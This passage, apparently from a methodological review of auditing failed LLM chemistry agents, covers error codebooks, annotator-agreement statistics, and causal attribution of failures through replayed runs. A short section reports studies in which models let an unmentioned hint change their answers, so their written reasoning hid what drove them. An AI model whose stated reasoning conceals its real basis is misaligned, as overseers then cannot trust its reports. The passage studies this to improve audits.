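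| Ríos-García and colleagues | Each step | Validation attempt, reasoning statement and unnecessary tool use, then wrong reasoning and early final answer | The agent checks its candidate well, requests a formula that cannot help, and dismisses the evidence |
| *Aegis* | The first failed subtask | Tool output processing failure | The agent has the spectra it needs and uses them wrongly |
| *ChemDeduce* | The whole run | Misread | The final inference contradicts an observation |

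Some of these labels are debatable. A ChemToolAgent annotator could choose "information oversight" because the agent disregards an earlier finding. The *Aegis* label applies only if no earlier subtask failed. If the agent had misread the first spectrum, the label would move to that subtask.

If an agent failed 100 times in exactly this way, all 100 failures would count as reasoning errors under the ChemToolAgent codebook, errors in processing tool output under the *Aegis* codebook, and misreadings under *ChemDeduce*'s. The step markers would produce 500 labels, 200 of them positive.

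The category names make the differences between errors harder to see. A "tool error" in ChemToolAgent means that the tool returned something wrong, whereas a "tool output processing failure" in *Aegis* means that the agent mishandled what the tool returned. "Misread" suggests that the agent could not interpret the spectrum, but this agent correctly read the doublet as three hydrogens and then disregarded that reading. Training it to read spectra better would not address this mistake.

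Researchers who want to compare error rates from two audits should therefore label a sample of traces from each with the same codebook. If the difference in rates disappears, it came from the definitions or the annotators.

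## How far do expert annotators agree?

Two chemists can apply the same codebook to the same trace and still choose different labels. If this happens often, an audit's percentages depend on who read the runs. Researchers check for this by having at least two people independently label some of the same runs, then measuring how well the labels match.

### How researchers measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who each labeled a random half of the runs "tool error" would still agree on about half of all the runs.

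Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if each annotator used each label as often as they did, but without looking at the runs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* describes kappa as the agreement in excess of chance, divided by the largest excess possible.

Suppose two chemists sort 100 failed runs into tool errors and agent errors. They agree on 45 tool errors and 45 agent errors, and disagree on the other ten runs, with each chemist calling five of them tool errors. Each chemist used each label 50 times, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

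Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label the same items. Other designs need other measures:

- **Fleiss' kappa** is for three or more annotators. The formula is the same, but pₒ is now the average share of annotator pairs who agree on an item. If three of four annotators say yes and one says no, three of the six possible pairs agree, so that item contributes 0.5. The chance term uses everyone's labels pooled together.
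- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, subtracted from one. It allows for missing labels, so it suits audits in which each annotator read only some of the runs. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others. If annotators have to name the step where a run went wrong, choosing step 12 instead of step 13 can count for less than choosing step 40.
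- **PABAK**, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is what kappa would be if both labels were equally common and both annotators used them equally often. For two labels, it is 2pₒ − 1.

Many studies describe kappa values in words. *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* uses the Landis–Koch scale, on which values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. These boundaries are only conventions, and the same level of agreement can fall in different bands depending on how common the labels are.

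### Why kappa falls when one label dominates

In each row of the next table, two chemists label 100 runs and agree on 90 of them. They split the ten disagreements evenly, as before. The rows differ only in the number of tool errors.

| Both say tool error | Both say agent error | Percent agreement | Cohen's κ | PABAK | Agreement on tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
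| 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0% |

The last column shows how many of the two chemists' combined "tool error" labels the other chemist matched. In the bottom row, each chemist found five tool errors, but never in the same run. Two people who each apply a label at random to 5% of runs will agree on 90.5% of them on average, so 90% agreement is no better than chance.

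Kappa can be unduly low even when annotators agree almost perfectly. Statisticians have argued about this problem since at least 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in two papers that Gwet cites in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*. Such cases became known as the kappa paradoxes and led to alternative coefficients. *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduces one of these, AC₁, as a more stable measure. AC₁ is 0.89 for the bottom row of the table.

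Whether that is an improvement depends on what the labels are for. Kappa understates the chemists' agreement if they only want to know whether most failures are the agent's fault, since they agree that most are. But if they want to find the tool errors so that someone can repair the tools, they have failed completely, and a coefficient of 0.89 doesn't show this. PABAK doesn't show it either, because with two labels it only rescales percent agreement, so 90% becomes 0.80 whatever the annotators disagreed about.

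Audits don't have to choose a side in this dispute. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) recommends always publishing the original results alongside kappa. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings, as in the last column above. Audits should do both, because the errors that matter most in chemistry, such as a dangerous instruction in a protocol, may well be rare.

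### Three experts and 25 traces

In addition to the traces their experts labelled by hand, Ríos-García and colleagues had a language model label 626 traces. The model marked passages as nodes, such as hypotheses, tests and evidence, and marked the links between them as edges, such as a piece of evidence contradicting a hypothesis. The published label for the isopropyl ester run, "contradiction without repair", comes from a pattern of these nodes and edges.

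Three domain experts then judged whether each of the model's labels on 25 of the traces was correct. Averaged over the pairs of experts, agreement was 92.6%, PABAK was 0.853, and Cohen's kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to nearly all the verdicts being "correct". They rely on PABAK instead and conclude that disagreements are rare.

The published percentages imply that two of the experts, R1 and R2, never rejected the same node. R1 accepted 92.8% of 543 nodes, so R1 rejected 39. R2 accepted 99.3% of 542, so R2 rejected four. They agreed on 92.1% of the 542 nodes they had in common, so they disagreed on 43, which equals their combined rejections (39 + 4).

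| | R2 accepted | R2 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1 accepted** | 499 | 4 | 503 |
| **R1 rejected** | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| **Total** | 538 | 4 | 542 |

This reconstructed table is almost certainly right, because it gives the published kappa of −0.014 and PABAK of 0.841. AC₁ would be 0.91. A reader who saw only one of these coefficients could conclude that the experts agreed almost perfectly or not at all, depending on which one it was.

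The two experts, R1 and R2, gave different verdicts on only 8% of the nodes. But the review was meant to find the model's mistakes, and they had no agreement about which labels were mistakes.

However, R2 rejected only four nodes, so the lack of overlap with R1's 39 proves little. Four nodes picked at random would have had about a 74% chance of missing all 39. Even if R1 had rejected all four of R2's nodes, kappa would have been only 0.175, because R1 rejected so many others.

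By the same calculation, the third expert, R3, rejected three of the 416 nodes that R1 also reviewed, and R1 had rejected all three. Of their 343 shared edges, R3 rejected 14, and R1 had rejected eight of those. Chance would produce about two shared edge rejections. So R1 and R3 share some idea of what a wrong label looks like, though R1 is stricter. Neither shares any rejections with R2. The overall kappa of 0.067 averages two values around 0.2 and four just below zero, so it doesn't describe any pair of experts well.

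The biggest difference is in how many labels each expert rejected.

| Expert | Nodes rejected | Edges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 39 of 543 (7.2%) | 56 of 433 (12.9%) |
| R2 | 4 of 542 (0.7%) | 1 of 433 (0.2%) |
| R3 | 3 of 416 (0.7%) | 14 of 343 (4.1%) |

By R1's judgments, the model gets about one link in eight wrong, while by R2's it almost never draws a wrong link. If R1 is right, the errors would matter a lot for patterns that depend on several links. The coefficients can't show who is right, so someone would have to review the 56 links R1 rejected to decide whether R1 was too strict or R2 too lenient.

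The experts also agreed with the model (95.7%) more than with one another (92.6%), which Ríos-García and colleagues take as a sign that the model's labels are about as good as an expert's. But the study's design makes this result likely, because an expert who accepts a label is counted as agreeing with the model. R1 disagreed with the model on 7.2% of the nodes and R2 on 0.7%. When two experts object to different labels, their disagreement with each other is the sum of their disagreements with the model, here 7.9%. The same would happen with any set of labels that reviewers mostly accept.

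### Agreement in studies of other agents

Studies of software and multi-agent systems have measured agreement between people who labelled traces themselves. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 software bugs that at least one of three AI tools had failed to fix. Four experienced programmers labelled the cases, with two working independently on each. They assigned one or more failure modes and, for the two tools that worked as agents, identified the step where the decisive failure emerged. Cohen's kappa for pairs of annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.77.

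This is good agreement for such a difficult task, and it took a lot of work. The annotators spent about 620 hours on the main round of labelling, or roughly two hours each time one of them read a case. Before that, two of them had spent about 100 hours on 50 traces to draft the codebook. The kappa for failure modes is harder to interpret, because Cohen's kappa assumes one label per item. When one annotator assigns two failure modes and the other assigns only one of them, the result depends on how the researchers count a partial match.

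Agreement was a little lower in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), where three people with experience debugging multi-agent systems read failed traces. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. The step is probably harder to agree on because a trace usually has many more steps than agents. The gap between 0.64 and the figures from Liu, Liu and colleagues is harder to interpret, because the coefficients, tasks and annotators were all different.

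Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, show how much agreement can vary within one study. They gave each of two language models half the information needed to solve a puzzle and let them talk. Four experts then read 100 of the conversations and answered four yes-or-no questions about each, without knowing which model they were reading or how well it had scored.

| Question about the conversation | Fleiss' κ |
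|---|---|
| Does every claim go back to something that one of the agents was given? | 0.398 |
| Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.650 |
| Did an agent combine both halves before the decisive claim? | 0.694 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before they finished? | 0.567 |

An expert can answer the second question after finding one request for a fact. Answering yes to the first requires checking every value in a long conversation, and a more careful expert will find more invented values. Sun and colleagues call the first question threshold-sensitive. Their experts shared a guideline with definitions, borderline cases and worked examples, so better instructions might not have helped much. In chemistry, I expect "Does this trace contain a hallucination?" to have the same problem, while "Did the agent check the charge before running the calculation?" should be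 easier.

Sun and colleagues' selection of conversations probably raised these figures. They sampled equal numbers of successes and failures and made sure that both answers to every question occurred. In a random sample, one answer might dominate, which would tend to lower kappa. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random sampling can substantially bias estimates of agreement.

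### Training, discussion and broad categories

Annotators agree more after discussion. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified explanations of why language models had failed. On one dataset, they agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases before any discussion (95% interval 50% to 86%). After they discussed their disagreements and aligned their definitions, they agreed on 88.2% of cases overall for one set of categories and 83.3% for another.

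Part of such a gain is real, because the definitions have improved. Part of it may come from an understanding shared only by the people who had the discussion, which is also a concern with MAST's kappa of 0.88. A codebook for French hospital pharmacists gives an idea of how much agreement can be lost. *Validation of an updated French national tool for reporting pharmacist interventions* reports a Fleiss' kappa for classifying problems with medicines of 0.630 in the internal validation and 0.419 in the external one. A chemist who reuses a published codebook should expect agreement closer to that of an external validation.

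The pharmacists' agreement also varied widely between categories. In the internal validation, kappa was 0.962 for the category that includes adverse drug reactions and 0.271 for products the patient had no medical reason to receive. Readers can't tell from an overall kappa that agreement in one category is so low that the category is of little use.

Broad categories produce higher agreement than narrow ones. Suppose two chemists sort 100 failed runs into wrong knowledge, wrong reasoning and tool error. They agree on 70 runs: 20 tool errors, 20 cases of wrong knowledge and 30 of wrong reasoning. On the other 30, one chemist chooses wrong knowledge and the other chooses wrong reasoning, with 15 in each direction. Kappa is 0.53. If the codebook merged wrong knowledge and wrong reasoning into "agent error", they would agree on every run and kappa would be 1, even though they would be no better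 at telling the two original categories apart.

Merging categories can never lower percent agreement, but it can lower kappa if it leaves one category that covers almost all the errors. In ChemToolAgent's exam audit, more than 90% of the errors were reasoning errors, so a kappa for the broad categories would depend on a few cases.

### How far do chemists agree about chemistry?

Chemists also disagree about molecules, so some disagreement between annotators is unrelated to agents or codebooks. Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram (2004) tested this at the drug company Pharmacia in *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*. The company was considering about 22,000 compounds for its collection and asked 13 medicinal chemists to strike out the undesirable ones from lists of about 2,000. Without telling the chemists, the researchers added to every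 list the same 250 compounds, which a very experienced colleague had already rejected.

*Derek Lowe considers what makes a good looking drug molecule*, a column by the medicinal chemist, gives the results. Any two chemists rejected the same compound only about 23% of the time, or 28% for the 250 hidden compounds. Most of the chemists reviewed more than one list, so they saw the hidden compounds again, and the second time they rejected only about half of the ones they had rejected before. Lowe suggests that the drudgery of going through 2,000 compounds may have contributed. Drudgery is also a risk when someone labels dozens of traces.

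Experts agree more on shorter and simpler tasks, but still imperfectly. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) showed chemists at Novartis pairs of molecules and asked them to pick one from each pair. Fleiss' kappa between the chemists was 0.40 and 0.32 in two preliminary rounds. Some pairs appeared twice, and the average Cohen's kappa between a chemist's first and second answers was 0.60 in one round and 0.59 in the other.

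The chemists differed a lot in how consistent they were with their own earlier choices. One was perfectly consistent in both rounds. The lowest kappa was 0.16, although that chemist still repeated 79% of their choices. If chemists often change their own minds about a question, they are unlikely to agree with one another about it.

Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, found a similar gap when 19 chemists selected promising starting points for drugs from about 4,000 small molecules. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the chemists' selections scored 0.52 against their own earlier choices and 0.28 against other chemists' choices. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the molecules, and they disliked most of those.

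The chemists in the same study accepted anywhere from 7% to 97% of the molecules, partly because they understood the job differently. Those who said they had picked only the best accepted 13% on average, while those who said they had excluded only the worst accepted 61%. R1 and R2 may have differed in the same way, with one rejecting every label that was not quite right and the other rejecting only clear mistakes.

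The chemists were also poor at explaining their choices. They reported using about eight criteria each, but statistical models could predict most chemists' selections from one or two. These often weren't the ones the chemist had named. One chemist's selections depended most on the size of the molecule, which that chemist hadn't listed. This is a problem for audits that settle disagreements by discussion, because discussion only works if people can say why they chose a label.

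Chemists would be more reliable in most audits than these studies suggest. The question of which of two molecules is more attractive has no correct answer, and Kutchukian and colleagues note that experts agree less when a problem has no single solution. Chemists agree more on more definite questions. In one earlier study that Kutchukian and colleagues cite, chemists' ratings of how easy a compound would be to make correlated well with one another (r² between 0.73 and 0.84), although in another the range was 0.50 to 0.63. In *The use of 2D fingerprint methods*, 143 experts judged whether pairs of molecules were similar, and about 90% or more gave the same answer for 59 of the 100 pairs.

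An audit includes some questions with clear answers and others that require judgment. Any chemist who looks at the isopropyl ester run will agree that a signal from three hydrogens is not a signal from six. Whether a proposed synthesis route is sensible, or whether an agent had enough evidence to stop testing, is more like the questions on which the Pharmacia and Novartis chemists disagreed.

### Why annotators disagree, and what to do about it

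Annotators sometimes disagree because one knows more than the others. In the *Crucible* run on hydroxide and fluoromethane, a chemist who does these calculations will notice that the basis set lacks diffuse functions, but an organic chemist may not. Discussion usually resolves this kind of disagreement, since the first chemist can point to a textbook. Voting may give the wrong answer, because two annotators who have never heard of diffuse functions will outvote the one who has.

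In other cases, annotators understand the chemistry but disagree because the codebook is ambiguous. For example, mistaking resorcinol for phenol fits two of *ChemDeduce*'s categories. More expertise won't resolve these disagreements. The researchers have to add a rule and relabel the earlier runs so that all the labels follow the same definition.

Annotators can also agree on everything that went wrong and still choose different steps. In the hydroxide run, one might mark the choice of basis set, and another the later decision to use the remaining computing time for other calculations. Correcting either step might have saved the run. *DoVer* (2025) describes runs in which the agents make several separate attempts, each with its own decisive error, which makes asking for a single step inherently ambiguous. In one attempt, the coordinating agent gave an invalid instruction, and the web-browsing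 agent made things worse by doing something unrelated.

Some of these disagreements disappear if the annotators say which question they are answering. In 88 runs where earlier annotators had marked the decisive step, Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the failure, meaning the earliest step that sent the run off course, and compared the two. They count a disagreement as real only if the origin comes after the decisive step, because otherwise both labels can be right.

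Annotators may also disagree because they had different information. For example, someone who has read only the full trace, and doesn't know that the scaffold shortened old messages, will blame the agent for failing to use an earlier result. Researchers can prevent this by giving all annotators the same tool descriptions, scaffold settings and task files.

Disagreement between annotators shows up only when two people label the same runs, but they don't both have to label every run. If true agreement is 80% and 40% is expected by chance, kappa is 0.67. A random sample of 50 runs will estimate kappa to within about 0.18, and a sample of 200 to within about 0.09. These margins assume one run per task.

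*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a sensible version of this check. One person labelled the whole dataset, with a language model as an auxiliary reviewer. A second person practised on other material, then labelled a sample of 150 failures and 50 steps that were not failures, without seeing any earlier labels or model output. The study reports human–LLM agreement separately from agreement between humans. Including steps that were not failures is a good idea because annotators may disagree about whether anything went wrong.

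When annotators label the same run differently, someone has to decide on the final label. In the study by Liu, Liu and colleagues, each pair of annotators first discussed their differences, and a senior researcher settled the rest, which came to less than 8% of the cases. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the process continued until all three annotators agreed. Both methods give every run one label, but the final labels look more certain than the first-round labels were. Unanimity after a discussion may also mean that one person argued harder. The agreement figure should therefore be calculated from the labels that people gave before they talked, as it is in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

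Publishing those original labels alongside the final ones would be better still. Readers could then see which categories the annotators confused, calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, and check whether a study's main finding holds under each annotator's labels. Learning that "wrong knowledge" is the most common error in one chemist's labels but the third most common in the other's would be more useful than a kappa. Some runs should probably keep two labels permanently. For example, nobody can tell from the trace why the agent in the isopropyl ester run reversed its conclusion, even if two chemists are made to agree on a reason.

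Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. One of StructChem's printed annotations marks a correct formula for a rotating molecule as an error, and a second annotator with the same misunderstanding would have agreed with it.

The reliability of labels is unknown when only one person labels each trace, as with the 773 traces that Ríos-García and colleagues' experts labelled by hand. If a team has only one chemist, that chemist can relabel a random sample a few weeks later without looking at the first labels. This can't show whether another chemist would agree, but if the chemist changes a third of the labels, the categories aren't yet reliable enough to count.

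## Can reading a trace show why the run failed?

A chemist who reads a trace can often point to a mistake. Calling that mistake the cause of the failure is a stronger claim, because it means the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently at that step. The trace contains only what the agent did, so it can't show whether this is true. To test the claim, someone has to change one thing and run the agent again.

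### First errors and decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When collection around this idea. They write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. If τ is a failed run and τ′ is the same run with one mistake corrected, the mistake is a decisive error when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

When a run has several decisive errors, the experts name the earliest. This may not be the first error in the trace, because an agent can repair a mistake or make one that never affects the answer.

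Suppose an agent has to compute the energy released when hydrogen burns, 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, and fails in three different ways.

| Run | What happens | First error | Decisive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2: the agent misspells a file name, then corrects it. Step 5: it enters no unpaired electrons for oxygen. Step 9: a check with two unpaired electrons gives a lower energy, but the agent keeps the old result. | Step 2 | Steps 5 and 9 |
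| B | Step 5: the agent enters no unpaired electrons for oxygen. Step 8: it counts one hydrogen molecule instead of two. | Step 5 | None |
| C | The agent makes no mistake, but the best method its tools offer is too inaccurate. | None | None |

In run A, correcting either step 5 or step 9 would give the right energy. In run B, correcting one mistake leaves the other in place, so neither is decisive by itself. If a codebook requires one decisive step, the annotator has to name one even in runs B and C.

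The verdict on run B depends on the assumption that the agent would miscount the hydrogen again. Under the definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues, correcting a mistake also means correcting the actions that follow it, so step 5 of run B is decisive. Two annotators can therefore disagree because one imagines a competent chemist taking over at step 5 and the other imagines the same agent carrying on. Agents also vary from run to run, so "would have succeeded" means "would have had a better chance of succeeding".

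Looking for the first error instead of the decisive one changes which step gets blamed in many runs. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace failures in 88 Who&When runs, and in 37 of them it picked an earlier step than the one human experts had marked as decisive. Nobody reran the agents with either step corrected, so these data can't show which step mattered more.

### Why careful reading can still mislead

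An agent's stated reasoning can omit something that affected its answer, even though it is the most tempting evidence in a trace. Researchers call reasoning faithful if the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. They can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistent behaviour. One common test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C and never mentions the hint, its reasoning omits something that changed the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which language models often did this.

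In a chemistry run, an example molecule in a tool's instructions could act as a hint. An agent might submit a close relative of that molecule and justify it with peaks from the spectrum. A chemist reading the trace would then look for a mistake in how the agent read the peaks, even though the example had determined the answer.

Newer models do better on such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to write long reasoning before they respond were generally more faithful, but "still not entirely faithful". Studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A worked calculation is therefore probably better evidence than a one-line justification at the end of a run. Earlier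 work cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, found that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so a good result for one agent doesn't show that another's reasoning is faithful.

Readers can also misjudge a trace because they usually know that the run failed, and people judge the same work more harshly when it ended badly. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, 191 doctors rated the quality of care in four written cases. In three of them, the doctors gave significantly lower ratings when the case ended badly than when it ended well or had no stated outcome. The exception was a case written to show excellent care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney had already reported this kind of bias in 1991 among anaesthetists reviewing cases.

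Knowing the outcome probably biases chemists too. An agent that names phenol after four tests may look efficient if the sample is phenol and hasty if it is resorcinol, although its evidence was equally thin in both cases. Hiding the outcome until the annotator has labelled the steps reduces this bias, but the labels still don't establish what caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished trace, "blinded or not", cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it.

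Even an accurate error label may show only where a run went wrong. In one *Crucible* task, GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction with an isoxazole additive. It considered whether the additive could poison the catalyst, dismissed the idea as "speculative", and predicted 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. "Wrong reasoning" is a fair label, and Liu and colleagues interpret the failure as the model giving more weight to general expectations than to evidence about this reaction.

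Their other results suggest a more general explanation, that GLM-5.3 may predict a high yield for almost any reaction. For reactions that yielded less than 20%, only one of 140 predictions by the 14 models came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield, and every model's average prediction was too high. If GLM-5.3 has this bias, its sentence about the additive had little influence on the number. Or it may not have known how strongly isoxazoles can interfere with palladium. Practice on failed reactions would address a general bias, whereas missing knowledge would require data on additives. Asking the same question without the additive would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the prediction stays near 80%, the additive played almost no part in it.

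Some causes of failure lie outside the agent's steps. In another *Crucible* run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations to find the energy difference between two shapes of a molecule. The tool rejected four because they exceeded the limit on computing time. The agent noted that the rest were "not enough for CBS", a standard extrapolation to an infinitely large basis set. It then guessed the missing energy by scaling a correction from the other shape and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. An annotator could blame the agent for planning calculations that needed so much computing time, for the scaling or for deciding to submit. But all eight calculations might have run with a higher limit, so the limit may also be a cause, and a codebook that labels only the agent's steps has no place to record it.

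*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes failures that pass through several components: a search returns outdated information, the agent bases a plausible plan on it, another agent carries out the plan correctly, and a checker notices too late. Attributing such a failure to one component would hide how they interacted. When the evidence doesn't distinguish between plausible causes, the work recommends recording the cause as "unresolved", an option that few codebooks offer.

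### What happens without the tools?

The simplest intervention is to remove a whole component. Liu and colleagues did this by rerunning all 14 models on *Crucible* with every tool call disabled. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | With tools | Without tools | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.545 | 0.239 | 0.306 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.531 | 0.242 | 0.289 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.450 | 0.181 | 0.269 |
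| GPT-oss-120b | 0.389 | 0.194 | 0.195 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.302 | 0.148 | 0.154 |

Every model scored much lower without the tools, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 0.243 to 0.113. Since only access to the tools changed, this is good evidence that they raise scores on these tasks. They may not help on every task, though. On the exam questions in the ChemToolAgent study, GPT-4o scored higher without tools, and the explanations for that remained hypotheses.

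Part of the fall was inevitable. The optimization tasks give no credit for reaction conditions that the agent hasn't tested, and without tools it couldn't test any. The molecular dynamics tasks are graded on output files that the agent could no longer produce. But these two groups make up only 70 of the 1,078 tasks, and they can explain less than 0.03 of GLM-5.3's fall.

The test doesn't show which tools mattered, because disabling all of them also removed Python and file handling. It also measures only the net effect, so tools that helped on 40 tasks out of 100 and hurt on 10 would raise the score as much as tools that helped on 30 and hurt on none. And it doesn't explain why GLM-5.3, with all its tools, still missed almost half of the available credit. Removing one tool at a time would be more informative, especially if a chemist then read the runs whose outcome changed.

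### Replaying a run with one step changed

Who&When labels each failure with the error whose correction would have saved the run. Confirming such a label requires a rerun, but the experts worked from the logs alone, so their labels are predictions. Three of them spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, and they discussed the 15–30% of labels they were unsure about until they agreed.

*DoVer* describes a way to test such predictions. A language model splits a failed run into separate attempts, names a suspected mistake in each, and writes a correction to the agents' plan or instructions. Software then restores the run to the point of the suspected mistake, inserts the correction, and lets the agents continue. It repeats this three times. The researchers tested 234 suspected mistakes this way, drawn from three sets of failed web-research tasks.

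| Verdict | Rule | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three reruns succeed | 49 (21%) |
| Partially validated | Fewer succeed, but at least two follow the correction and get more than 20% further | 16 (7%) |
| Refuted | Fewer succeed, and at least two follow the correction without getting more than 20% further | 46 (20%) |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, often because the agents did not follow the correction | 123 (53%) |

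GPT-4o proposed the mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often a human expert is right. The reruns refuted almost as many hypotheses as they validated, so a plausible diagnosis can easily fail its test. A refuted diagnosis may still be partly right. In run B, the spin state was wrong, but correcting it alone would change nothing.

In one of the inconclusive cases, the label was misleading. The diagnosis was that the coordinating agent had become stuck in planning, which would have led someone to try to improve the plans. The correction was to have the web-browsing agent jump to the bottom of a page, but that agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added one and improved how the agent handled PDFs, the method could solve this case and two others.

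*DoVer* also reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the existing label for the single faulty step uncertain in 14. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts with separate mistakes, five involved mistakes shared between agents, and in seven the researchers saw no clear error at the labelled step (some cases had more than one of these problems). They also found that several different corrections can each repair the same run.

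### How much of a repair is luck?

A successful rerun is weak evidence by itself, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. If an uncorrected run succeeds in 20% of replays, at least two of three replays will succeed about 10% of the time, which is enough for the verdict "validated" even if the correction did nothing. The risk grows with the number of corrections tried. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any of several proposed replacements leads to success. With five replacements that have no effect and a 10% chance of success each time, the step would be counted as responsible 41% of the time.

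Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They restore a simulated office environment to the moment before a chosen step and let the agent continue five times after a new action and five times after its original action. Their score is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five with the old one, the causal repair is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. The runs with the old action are the placebo, and they matter even for failures that look systematic. Canale and Soulis began with 78 failed runs on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. When they replayed these runs unchanged, 16 succeeded at least twice in five tries, so they excluded those 16.

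A repair can also work without correcting the original mistake. Telling an agent the right molecule would make almost any structure-elucidation run succeed, whatever had gone wrong. Canale and Soulis reduce this problem by allowing only one replacement action and deleting any free-text explanation from it, but they note that an effective repair still need not identify the earliest cause. For five of their 62 remaining failures, no repair proposed by any of the 13 models worked. Those runs may have had no single decisive error, or the models may have failed to find it.

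The same method could distinguish between three explanations for the run in which the agent rejected an isopropyl ester and then submitted it. Each test would restart the agent just after it rejected the ester in message 18.

| Possible reason for submitting the ester | Change to the run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It distrusted the simulated spectrum | State that the simulator counts hydrogens correctly | It submits the ester less often |
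| It had no better candidate | Supply a list that includes the right structure | It chooses the right structure |
| It had to submit something | Allow the answer "undetermined" | It gives that answer |

Each test needs unchanged restarts for comparison. More than one reason could also turn out to be right.

Researchers can also run the test in the opposite direction, by inserting an error into a successful run. Jin and colleagues describe Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures made this way, which includes only runs that failed after the error was inserted. This shows that the inserted error was enough to make that run fail. It doesn't show whether agents make the same errors unprompted, or how often.

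When errors interact, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average the benefit of each correction over every possible order of corrections. If a run contains two errors, each receives a share of one half whether either correction would be enough or both are necessary. A developer who saw only the shares wouldn't know whether to fix one error or both.

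### Do experts mark the steps that matter?

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how the chance of success changed during failed runs of an agent that fixed bugs in real software. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and counted how often it succeeded. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the damage done by step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). Over a failed run, the damage adds up to the chance of success the agent had at the start.

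For example, if the chance of success falls from 60% to 45%, then to 20%, then to zero, the three drops make up 25%, 42% and 33% of the loss. In 30 of 47 failed runs, as in this example, no single drop accounted for half of the loss.

A person with a software-engineering background also read 30 of the failed runs, without knowing how they had ended. This reader marked a first mistake in 23 and found none in the other seven. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success before and after 10 of the marked steps, and it didn't drop at five of them. Four language models did no better. Of 95 different steps they marked, the chance of success didn't drop at 64 and dropped by 20 points or more at only four. Each estimate could rest on as few as 16 restarts, so noise may have hidden small drops, but large ones would usually have shown.

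The largest drop in success rate typically came early, about 28% of the way through the run, and usually when the agent was reading or searching. In one run, a search led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before the search and in none from after it. Someone reading the trace would have little reason to mark that search as a mistake.

However, a step that doesn't lower the chance of success can still be a decisive error. The measurement compares the step with what the same agent usually does at that point, not with the correct action. If an agent always enters the wrong spin state for oxygen, its chance of success is zero before and after that step, yet correcting the spin state could rescue every run. A chemist who marks a habitual mistake may therefore be right about what to fix, even when the measurement shows no drop. Shen and colleagues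 used only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which makes such habits less likely to decide the outcome.

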